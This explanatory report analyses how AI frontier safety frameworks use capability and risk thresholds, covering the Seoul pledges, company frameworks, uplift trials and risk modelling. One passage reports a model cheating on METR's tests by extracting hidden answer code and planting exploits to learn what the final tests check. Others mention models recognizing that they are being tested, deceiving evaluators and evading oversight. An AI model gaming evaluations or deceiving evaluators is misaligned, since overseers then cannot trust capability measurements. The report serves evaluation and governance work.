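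Anthropic's capability thresholds specify the attackers' skill and, for novel weapons, their resources, so the related objection that capability thresholds ignore attackers, access and defenses is only partly true of them. They leave out how many such attackers exist and whether they can get unrestricted use of the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that whether people can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. If he is right, a capability test on a version without safeguards measures the danger the company would face if its safeguards failed. The result can be a good reason to require safeguards, but it is a poor measure of the harm to expect once they are working.

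The last objection is that dangerous and useful abilities are often the same. A model that troubleshoots experiments can speed up both vaccine research and weapons work, and OpenAI defines its whole biological and chemical category as the ability to accelerate research and widen access to it. A red line on such an ability would rule out its beneficial uses along with the harmful ones.

With paired safeguards, the developer can leave the ability in place and control who uses it. Anthropic exempts trusted users from its classifiers partly for this reason, so a vetted vaccine laboratory can get answers that the public can't. Honest researchers who haven't been vetted still can't get those answers. A risk threshold doesn't solve this problem either, since it limits harm and doesn't count benefits unless a regulator raises the limit to allow for them.

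### Four test cases

Four cases show how the two triggers differ. In each, the capability trigger is Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. The risk trigger is again an invented limit, under which a release may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the annual probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

Two developers might finish equally capable models, both above the capability threshold. One keeps its model on its own servers behind classifiers, and the other publishes the weights. The capability trigger applies to both. If analysts estimate that the hosted model adds 0.2 points of risk and the open one 0.9, and the risk threshold lies between those estimates, the risk trigger applies only to the open model. Treating the models differently seems right, because anyone can strip the protections from published weights.

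A capability scheme can reach the same answer one step later, when it requires adequate safeguards. The developer of the hosted model can cite its classifiers, but the other developer has few safeguards to cite. Test results may also differ, even if the two models are identical, because an attacker may be able to get more out of a model whose weights are released. OpenAI reassesses a model before releasing its weights and says that testing should then include fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), since attackers could also fine-tune the model.

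In the second case, a hosted model stays the same while a rival releases an equally capable one. A capability threshold with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, still applies. If the developer instead compares its model with whatever is currently available, the extra help its model provides may no longer be "significant", and the threshold may stop applying. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost". A limit on marginal risk has the same weakness if the baseline includes the rival's model, while a limit on total risk could start to apply even though the developer's model hasn't changed.

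The first developer's duty should continue after the rival's release, because the first developer's model is as useful to an attacker as before. A capability trigger with a fixed baseline is the simplest way to get this result. If the rival has published its weights, some of the first developer's safeguards may prevent very little. That would be a reason to review those safeguards rather than to declare that the model has fallen below the threshold.

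In the third case, the model again stays the same, but companies that make DNA to order begin to screen every request and hospitals stock an effective treatment. These defenses lower the estimated added probability from 0.8 points to 0.3, so the risk trigger no longer applies, but the capability trigger still does because the model can give the same help.

The risk trigger is right in principle, since safeguards justified by the old danger may not be justified by the new one. But a regulator should want good evidence before relaxing them, because screening can lapse and an attacker may choose a different pathogen. Capability thresholds also contain assumptions about defenses, which can be updated. OpenAI justifies its Critical biological level partly by the lack of societal safeguards against a new pathogen. Under Anthropic's wording, a weapon whose effects doctors can easily treat may no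 longer have "serious potential" for catastrophe. A scheduled review of the threshold could account for such changes without a new risk estimate for every release. The review would also have to consider whether defenses have weakened, since that can make a model below the old threshold dangerous.

The fourth case is a weak model that a billion people use. It can't help anyone build a weapon, so the capability trigger doesn't apply. Suppose its bad medical advice kills one user in five million each year, or 200 people. The risk limit above doesn't apply either, because no single attack kills 1,000 people. But the model would exceed a limit of 100 expected deaths per year from all causes connected with it. A risk threshold can therefore cover this model, but only if whoever writes it decides to add small harms together.

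Some duty does seem right, but not the one designed for weapons. Guarding the weights against theft would not protect these users, whereas better medical answers might save many of them. OpenAI's framework tracks only severe harms that are immediate or irremediable. It deliberately leaves out most diffuse harms, which OpenAI handles elsewhere. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold" because one entry, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access. A similar threshold based on the number of users would cover the weak model, and the developer could measure that number far more easily than capability or risk.

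## The intolerable-risk thresholds pledged at Seoul

Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks well before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the summit. On 21 May, 16 companies each promised to have a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

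### What the companies promised

In the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company pledges to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also pledges to check whether a model has reached a threshold and how close it has come, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. It takes input on the thresholds from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate.

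The duty to stop comes two paragraphs later in the text. A company may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that

residual risk < threshold

If no safeguards can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A note at the end of the pledge lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other factors. But the duty to stop depends on whether risk stays below the threshold, which only makes sense for a risk threshold. A model that crosses a capability threshold stays above it however good its safeguards are, so a literal reading of the pledge would forbid it. Any more lenient reading needs a separate standard for when risks are "adequately mitigated", which the pledge doesn't supply.

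A threshold based on safeguards doesn't account for how capable the model is. A company could call the risk intolerable when more than 1% of attempts to get around its filters succeed, but that rate would be harmless for a weak model and possibly disastrous for a strong one. A threshold based on context might prohibit using a model to run a power grid but leave the same model unrestricted as a public chatbot.

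The text specifies no probability, severity, period or baseline. It states that breaches of a threshold should be assessable, but not who should be able to assess them. It also covers only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that has fallen behind may have no model covered by the thresholds, although it has still promised to publish a framework.

### The governments' statement

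A day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or self-replication. The countries aimed to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society before the French summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

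Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and governments would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. In their pledge, the companies left room for government thresholds by saying that their own should align with international agreements their home governments have joined.

Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds existed yet. Companies have therefore had to decide which risks are severe and when a severe risk becomes intolerable.

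### What the companies wrote

| Company and version | What sets off the duty | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Described abilities and, in one entry, heavy reliance on AI | Capability, partly usage |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025, under revision in August 2026) | Described abilities at two levels, High and Critical | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Described abilities, some defined by the expected harm they would add | Capability, partly worded as harm |
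| Meta (2025) | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to a catastrophic outcome | Outcome, judged largely from capability |
| Microsoft (2025) | Help to attackers of a stated skill, on a scale from low to critical | Capability, although Microsoft calls the levels risk levels |
| Amazon (2025) | For cyberattacks, "material uplift" beyond public research and tools | Capability, relative to what is available |
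| xAI (August 2025) | Results on chosen tests | Test score |
| G42 (2025) and Magic (2024) | Described abilities | Capability |
| Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA (2025) | No capability threshold | None of the usual kind |

None of these companies sets a maximum probability for a stated harm. Cohere and NVIDIA rate likelihood and severity but don't define how much risk they would accept. Naver's most precise trigger only requires it to reassess its models, which it does every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

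Meta's outcome-based approach differs most from the others. Meta names three catastrophic outcomes for cyberattacks and three for chemical and biological weapons. One is widespread economic damage from fraud. In the matching threat scenario, a model runs a long scam from beginning to end, gaining the victim's trust and moving the money, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Meta then lists the abilities this would require, such as planning over many steps and using software tools.

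This shows why an ability matters, and the price comparison gives testers something specific to look for. But Meta's staff can't observe the outcome before release, so they have to judge it largely from what the model can do. The framework also gives no probability that a scenario, once possible, would lead to the outcome, so its thresholds are not limits on risk.

xAI is the hardest to classify. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks more than most companies do. xAI's framework, however, describes its numerical thresholds as ones the company "may utilize". Jackson and colleagues found them only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training its models to refuse and planned to add thresholds later.

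xAI also defines a catastrophic misuse event as one causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but xAI may not be the stricter company. Neither gives a probability, and a 10% chance of 100 deaths might be acceptable to one company while a 0.01% chance of 5,000 was unacceptable to the other.

Even the capability thresholds would give different results for the same model. Suppose a model lets attackers of every skill level find and exploit new software flaws at a fifth of the previous cost, and no public tool does the same. Amazon's threshold would probably apply, because it requires material uplift for a moderately skilled attacker. Magic's would not, because it requires at least a tenfold cost reduction. Meta's would depend on whether the model can automatically find flaws that take expert teams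 a month or more on average. All three companies could still claim to have kept the Seoul pledge.

### Who kept the promise

By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and METR found that 12 of the 20 had published frameworks. It checked each framework for nine elements, including capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment or development. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a weak clause counted as much as a strong one.

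*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the same 12 frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risk.

| Company | Capability threshold | Can halt deployment | Can halt development | Overall grade |
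|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
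| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Of the 16 original signatories, ten had published a framework. Eight of those frameworks included capability thresholds, and six of the eight also set conditions for halting both deployment and development. Those six came closest to meeting the pledge on paper, but even their halting clauses varied in strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores none of the 12 companies it assesses above 50% for a clear policy of stopping when safeguards fall short.

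METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu signed at Seoul, while 01.AI and Minimax joined later. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said at Seoul that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit. Among the other signatories, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

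The grades were especially low for risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Meta did best because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, which earned it 75% on the qualitative part. No company scored above 10% for stating its tolerance as a severity combined with a probability.

Nearly every company also scored zero for seeking outside guidance on its risk tolerance. This is more damaging than a low score on a practice borrowed from aviation, because outside input on thresholds was part of the pledge.

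The overall grades call for some caution because the researchers graded documents rather than conduct, and a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. Some scores also depend on judgment, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable, since anyone can search the frameworks for a probability. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54% overall, against a median of 18%, but none of those peers has a complete risk tolerance it could copy.

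The pledge allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. The graders found that companies had weakened several commitments without clearly explaining why. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research had given doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version in August. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, but it explained its reasons at length.

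Both assessments cover Anthropic's framework from before that change. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of the policy from 2026. In April, Google DeepMind added another capability trigger, an earlier warning stage. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this stage as a level that requires assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. By late 2026 the leading companies were still revising their frameworks, and part of the pledge had become law in California, which requires large developers to publish a framework.

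### The case against capability-only limits

Several of these gaps were already visible when the French summit took place. Berkeley researchers Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that companies were defining intolerable risk too narrowly. Their definition includes severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy and social values, whether it comes from one attack or from many smaller failures. Their eight risk categories range from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and mass unemployment.

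Their first argument against relying on capability alone is that a model can cause harm through what it does badly. A model that assesses loan applications may wrongly reject members of one group, and a test for dangerous abilities wouldn't reveal this. Other harms, such as the loss of trust caused by misinformation, build up through many uses that each look minor. Models can also be more capable together than alone, so testing them one at a time may understate what a group of them can do.

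Capability thresholds were designed for a different problem, so the first two points are reasons to supplement them with other triggers rather than abandon them. The third point is a more direct criticism, because attackers can combine models too. Developers could partly address it by testing a model together with the tools and other models an attacker is likely to have.

The thresholds that Raman and colleagues recommend are mostly about capability. The proposed threshold for weapons is reached when a model is "substantially more useful" for malicious purposes than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. The one for deception is reached when a model can mislead evaluators substantially and persistently. The threshold for discrimination depends on results, because it requires both a substantial disparity between groups and a failure to meet industry standards of fairness.

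Raman and colleagues would ideally add likelihoods to all of these. They acknowledge that giving a novice weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of getting the materials. Without reliable estimates of that chance, they prefer a low capability threshold.

They also want a margin of safety, so that the duty begins when the increase in risk is substantial but not yet severe. For models whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the level of a human expert. Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because in early 2025 users could get around virtually all of them. OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that safeguards have since improved, but not enough to make a margin unnecessary.

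A similar choice arises when measurements are uncertain. Suppose the limit on uplift is 10 percentage points, and a study estimates 6 points with a confidence interval from 0 to 12. The model passes if the rule uses the estimate itself and fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues describe both rules but recommend a larger study when the interval includes the limit. That is sensible if the developer holds back the release in the meantime. Raman and colleagues also oppose treating every detectable increase as intolerable, because this would punish developers for running sensitive tests.

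Their use of "intolerable" is less consistent. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them. Yet they also say that some of their thresholds should lead to more risk management rather than an immediate halt. Both can be true only if the thresholds lie below the level of intolerable risk and serve as warnings. A model could then cross an "intolerable risk threshold" without posing an intolerable risk, which is likely to confuse anyone applying the threshold.

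Raman and colleagues don't think companies should choose these thresholds alone. They cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set them. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately after a breach, so the obstacles to halting are more likely to be commercial and political than technical.

### Whether a capability can be intolerable

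The Seoul text applies the word "intolerable" to risks, with good reason. Jackson and colleagues point out that the same capability can pose a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable one in another, depending on safeguards and threats. OpenAI acted on this view when it released Astra.

Someone who favors capability limits could answer that no safeguard is good enough for some abilities. The clearest case is a model whose weights are published, because the developer can neither monitor the model nor withdraw it. Another is a model that can deceive evaluators, because the developer could no longer trust the tests behind its risk estimate. In these cases, a rule might in practice have to treat the ability itself as intolerable.

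But the reason would still be the risk, which a developer can't keep low after publishing a model's weights and can't show to be low if the model is deceptive. Better safeguards or tests could change the judgment even if the ability stayed the same. "Intolerable capability" is therefore shorthand for an ability that no available safeguard can make acceptably safe. A company that uses the term in its framework should say which safeguards it considered and why they would fail, so that it can revisit the judgment when one of them improves.

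Most of the companies' thresholds concern abilities that safeguards might make acceptable. The pledge is best read as presuming that a model above such a threshold poses an intolerable risk until its developer shows otherwise. The developer would then need to state how low the remaining risk has to be to be tolerable.

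## How well capability and risk can be measured

Developers cannot directly test whether a novice could use their model to make and release a biological weapon, because the only conclusive test would be an actual attack. Testers instead measure performance on substitute tasks and judge what the results imply about a real attack. Estimating risk requires the same judgment, plus further guesses about attackers and defenses.

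### From a written threshold to a test score

Testers usually divide the task into steps and choose a proxy test for the steps that stop most attackers. The cheapest proxies are sets of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, got 43.8% of the questions right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. But someone making a biological weapon also has to keep samples sterile and notice when cells look unhealthy, and a written test doesn't measure those skills.

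A score also depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Taking the best of several attempts can by itself raise a score a lot. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and an attacker who can recognize a correct answer can use whichever attempt succeeds. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low capability unless the testers tried hard to elicit the model's best performance.

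Developers can allow for such errors with a safety margin, by acting on a score below the one that would indicate danger. Anthropic's first policy included a "6x scaling buffer", meant to leave room for models to grow before the next round of tests. The company later conceded that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, so the margin was a matter of judgment.

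### Ruling in and ruling out

Testers rule out a capability by showing that the model fails at something any model with that capability could do. They rule it in by showing that the model succeeds at something at least as hard as the threshold describes. Few tests can do both. A model that fails a basic virology exam can't guide a novice through making a virus, but a model that passes may also be unable to. If novices using the model completed the whole laboratory procedure, that would come close to ruling the capability in, but if they failed, it might only be because they had too little time.

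If a model has passed all the easy tests for a capability but hasn't taken the hard one, its developer can't rule the capability out but hasn't shown that the model has it either. This conclusion has become more common because newer models get nearly everything right on the easy tests, while the hard ones take months and, in biology, may be too dangerous to run. Companies also have a reason to prefer this conclusion, since wrongly treating a model as capable is less dangerous than missing a real capability.

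Anthropic reached this conclusion about biological weapons for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, after ruling out the ability for every earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly states that the company is "treating" three new models as High in biology and cybersecurity. Under that wording, the safeguards apply whether or not anyone has proved that the models have the ability.

In practice this lowers the threshold, because the duty starts when the easy tests stop being informative, which may be well before a model has the ability described in the framework. That is acceptable for safeguards a developer would soon need anyway, but a poor basis for a permanent ban.

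### What uplift trials have found

A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, so it comes closest to measuring what a phrase like "significantly help" describes. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group scored 25% and the group with the model scored about 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold increase would indicate significant risk.

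The research group Epoch AI found it unclear where this cut-off came from. It also noticed that five times the control group's 25% is 125%, so even a perfect score would have fallen short unless the scale went above 100%. A ratio also depends as much on the control group as on the model. If the controls had scored 10%, the same 63% would have been a sixfold increase and passed the cut-off. Anthropic didn't state exactly how much expertise the participants had, so readers can't tell whether 25% was a typical score for the people Anthropic was worried about.

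Someone with a written plan is still far from having a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison into a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

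The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who couldn't (6.6%). The models had answered hard virology questions better than experts, but they didn't measurably help novices complete all three tasks.

The models may still have helped, however. With so few successes, the true ratio between the groups could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with the models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference just missed statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers pooled all the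 tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results largely rule out a fivefold effect for average novices using mid-2025 models, but not a twofold one. They are weaker evidence about determined attackers, since some participants hardly used the models and 40% of those who had them never uploaded a photograph of their work. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so lack of effort doesn't fully explain the results. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, a weakness that newer tools have reduced. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the tested models were no longer the best available. A developer can't wait this long before each release, so it has to extrapolate from a trial of older models or rely on faster, less realistic tests.

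### When the scoring rule decides the result

Automated tests are faster, but a model can cheat on them. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its trial submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

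| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

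METR said none of the three figures was robust, but it still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That was reasonable for a model that seemed ordinary on other measures. But a trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it, which is when a capability trigger matters most. Scores are even harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested, as this one often did.

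### How OpenAI ruled Astra in

OpenAI's verdict on Astra moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding within a month. The company had assessed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cybersecurity. It based the first Astra verdict, in early August, on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, two weeks before the definite finding, still described the evidence as "preliminary" and said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

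Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not establish whether it had reached the threshold, because a test can't measure how much more a model could do once it gets everything right. On the newer set of browser flaws, a version of Astra with fewer restrictions than most users would get ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. This showed rapid progress, but outperforming an older model doesn't establish that Astra has reached a fixed threshold.

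The strongest evidence came from previously unknown flaws, because Astra couldn't have memorized them. OpenAI reports that, in addition to the attack on a hardened browser described earlier, Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user's account complete control of the machine. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so there is little room to dispute what the model did.

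It is less clear whether this meets the threshold, because the threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems without human intervention. OpenAI reports successes against a browser and an operating system in expert-led assessments, but doesn't say how much the experts steered the model. Extending these results to "many" systems is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software and many critical systems run on them.

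### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has moved from a test of one model toward a forecast about the whole company. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. The lower, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper was the ability to dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

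On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the lower threshold. It added that ruling out that a model had met it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because Anthropic would do much of the work the threshold required without first settling whether a model had reached it.

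Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy redefined the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice as much progress or twice as much work per researcher, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant twice as much progress. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

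In the policy's example of doubling, computation and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years of such progress in one year would mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

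Several kinds of evidence bear on this threshold, and they measure different things. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate measures how much of the work is automated, but a company can automate a quarter of its work without progressing twice as fast.

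METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 11-week investigation found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Estimated productivity gains can be much larger than the speedup in benchmark scores, which is why Anthropic had to specify which kind of doubling it meant.

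The interval includes 2, so the measurement alone can't establish whether progress has doubled. The baseline is uncertain too. If AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, METR's comparison understates how much faster research is than it would be without AI. But if AI caused only a little over half of the acceleration, it raised the rate to about 1.5 times the old one. The estimate has also changed quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier and at about 1.7 in a later document, and that it reached 1.9 when unreleased models were included.

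METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the evidence, most of which Anthropic kept out of the published version. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

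Five days after METR's report, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build. Zinner points out that a day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerns a trend and the documentation concerns one model. An early declaration makes sense, since measuring a rate of progress takes months and the safeguards would otherwise come late. But this capability trigger now depends on a forecast, and critics object to risk triggers for the same reason.

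### Building a risk estimate

An analyst estimating risk starts with a risk model, a map of the steps from an AI model's capabilities to a harm. One common form, the event tree, begins with an event, such as a criminal group deciding to attack a hospital, and splits at each later step into success and failure. The analyst gives each branch a probability that takes the earlier steps into account, then multiplies the probabilities along the path that ends in harm. The earlier steps matter because a group skilled enough to break into the network is also more likely than average to avoid detection.

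A fault tree works backward from the harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Jackson and colleagues consider fault trees good for finding root causes but too static for AI systems that keep changing. The analyst can also replace each probability with a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from every range thousands of times and records how the results vary. The ranges usually come from past data, which hardly exist for catastrophes involving AI.

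Analysts therefore turn to expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' probability estimates. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, and others have experts discuss and revise their estimates. An analyst can also combine an expert's estimate with observed results by treating the estimate as a small set of data. If an estimate of 10% gets the weight of 20 cases, it counts as 2 successes in 20. If attackers then succeed in 9 of 30 real attempts, the combined estimate is 11 in 50, or 22%.

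Experts can overestimate or underestimate what AI will do. Before the laboratory trial described above, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with the models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so they overestimated both the novices and the help the models would give. Experts underestimated AI's ability at phishing (sending fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password). A 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite projected that AI would match human experts, who got 30% of targets to click, only under optimistic assumptions about its progress. Two years later, an automated system got 54% to click, about as many as the human experts in the same experiment.

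### The Berkeley phishing network

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine such partial evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. When new evidence changes one node, software recalculates the probabilities for all the nodes connected to it.

Their example, from January 2026, links factors such as how well AI writes and how well email filters work to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. A simplified version with mostly invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose AI has written 60% of phishing emails to an expert standard and the rest are crude. Filters let through 20% of the expert emails and 5% of the crude ones. Recipients fall for 54% of the expert emails that reach them and 12% of the crude ones, which are the click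 rates from the experiment with the automated system. The chance that a given email succeeds is then

(0.6 × 0.20 × 0.54) + (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.12) = 0.067, or 6.7%

If a new filter stops 97% of the expert emails, the result falls to 1.2%. That is a realistic improvement, since an AI model in the same experiment detected about 97% of phishing emails without any false alarms. An analyst can also use the network to work backward from an outcome to its likely causes and find which factor contributes most to the risk. For example, if an employee has fallen for an email under the old filter, the probability that it was an expert email is 0.0648 ÷ 0.0672, or 96%.

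Jackson and colleagues didn't calculate a risk figure with their network. They found plenty of published evidence, but no standard method for turning a test score into a probability. Even with a complete network, estimating the damage would take several more steps, because a successful email is only the start of an attack. They also acknowledge that such a network is hard to validate, because there is no record of intolerable outcomes to compare it with. They suggest indirect checks instead, such as whether the network would have predicted recent incidents.

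Barrett and colleagues modeled more of the chain for AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025 work that Jackson and colleagues describe. They adapted MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They acknowledge that practical models often treat each step as either a success or a failure. Such models can't represent an attacker who steals half the data, or who fails at one step but learns something useful for the next.

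### How uncertainty grows along a chain

Suppose an attack requires five steps, and the analyst's best estimate is that each has a 20% chance of success if the earlier steps succeed. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.2^5, or 0.032%. Now suppose the analyst knows each step's probability only to within a factor of three, so each could be as low as 6.7% or as high as 60%.

| How the errors combine | Error in either direction | Range for the whole attack |
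|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 3^5 = 243 times | 0.00013% to 7.8% |
| Independently of each other | About 3^√5 = 12 times | 0.0027% to 0.37% |

The square root appears because some estimates will be too high and others too low, so independent errors partly cancel. This more favorable case may not hold, because experts who share a mistaken view of attackers will make the same kind of error at every step, which brings the result closer to the first row.

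If the limit is 0.1%, the best estimate is well below it, but the upper end of the range exceeds it in both rows. Even if the errors are independent, the analyst would have to know each step to within a factor of about 1.6 to know the final probability to within a factor of three. Few of the inputs discussed here are that precise.

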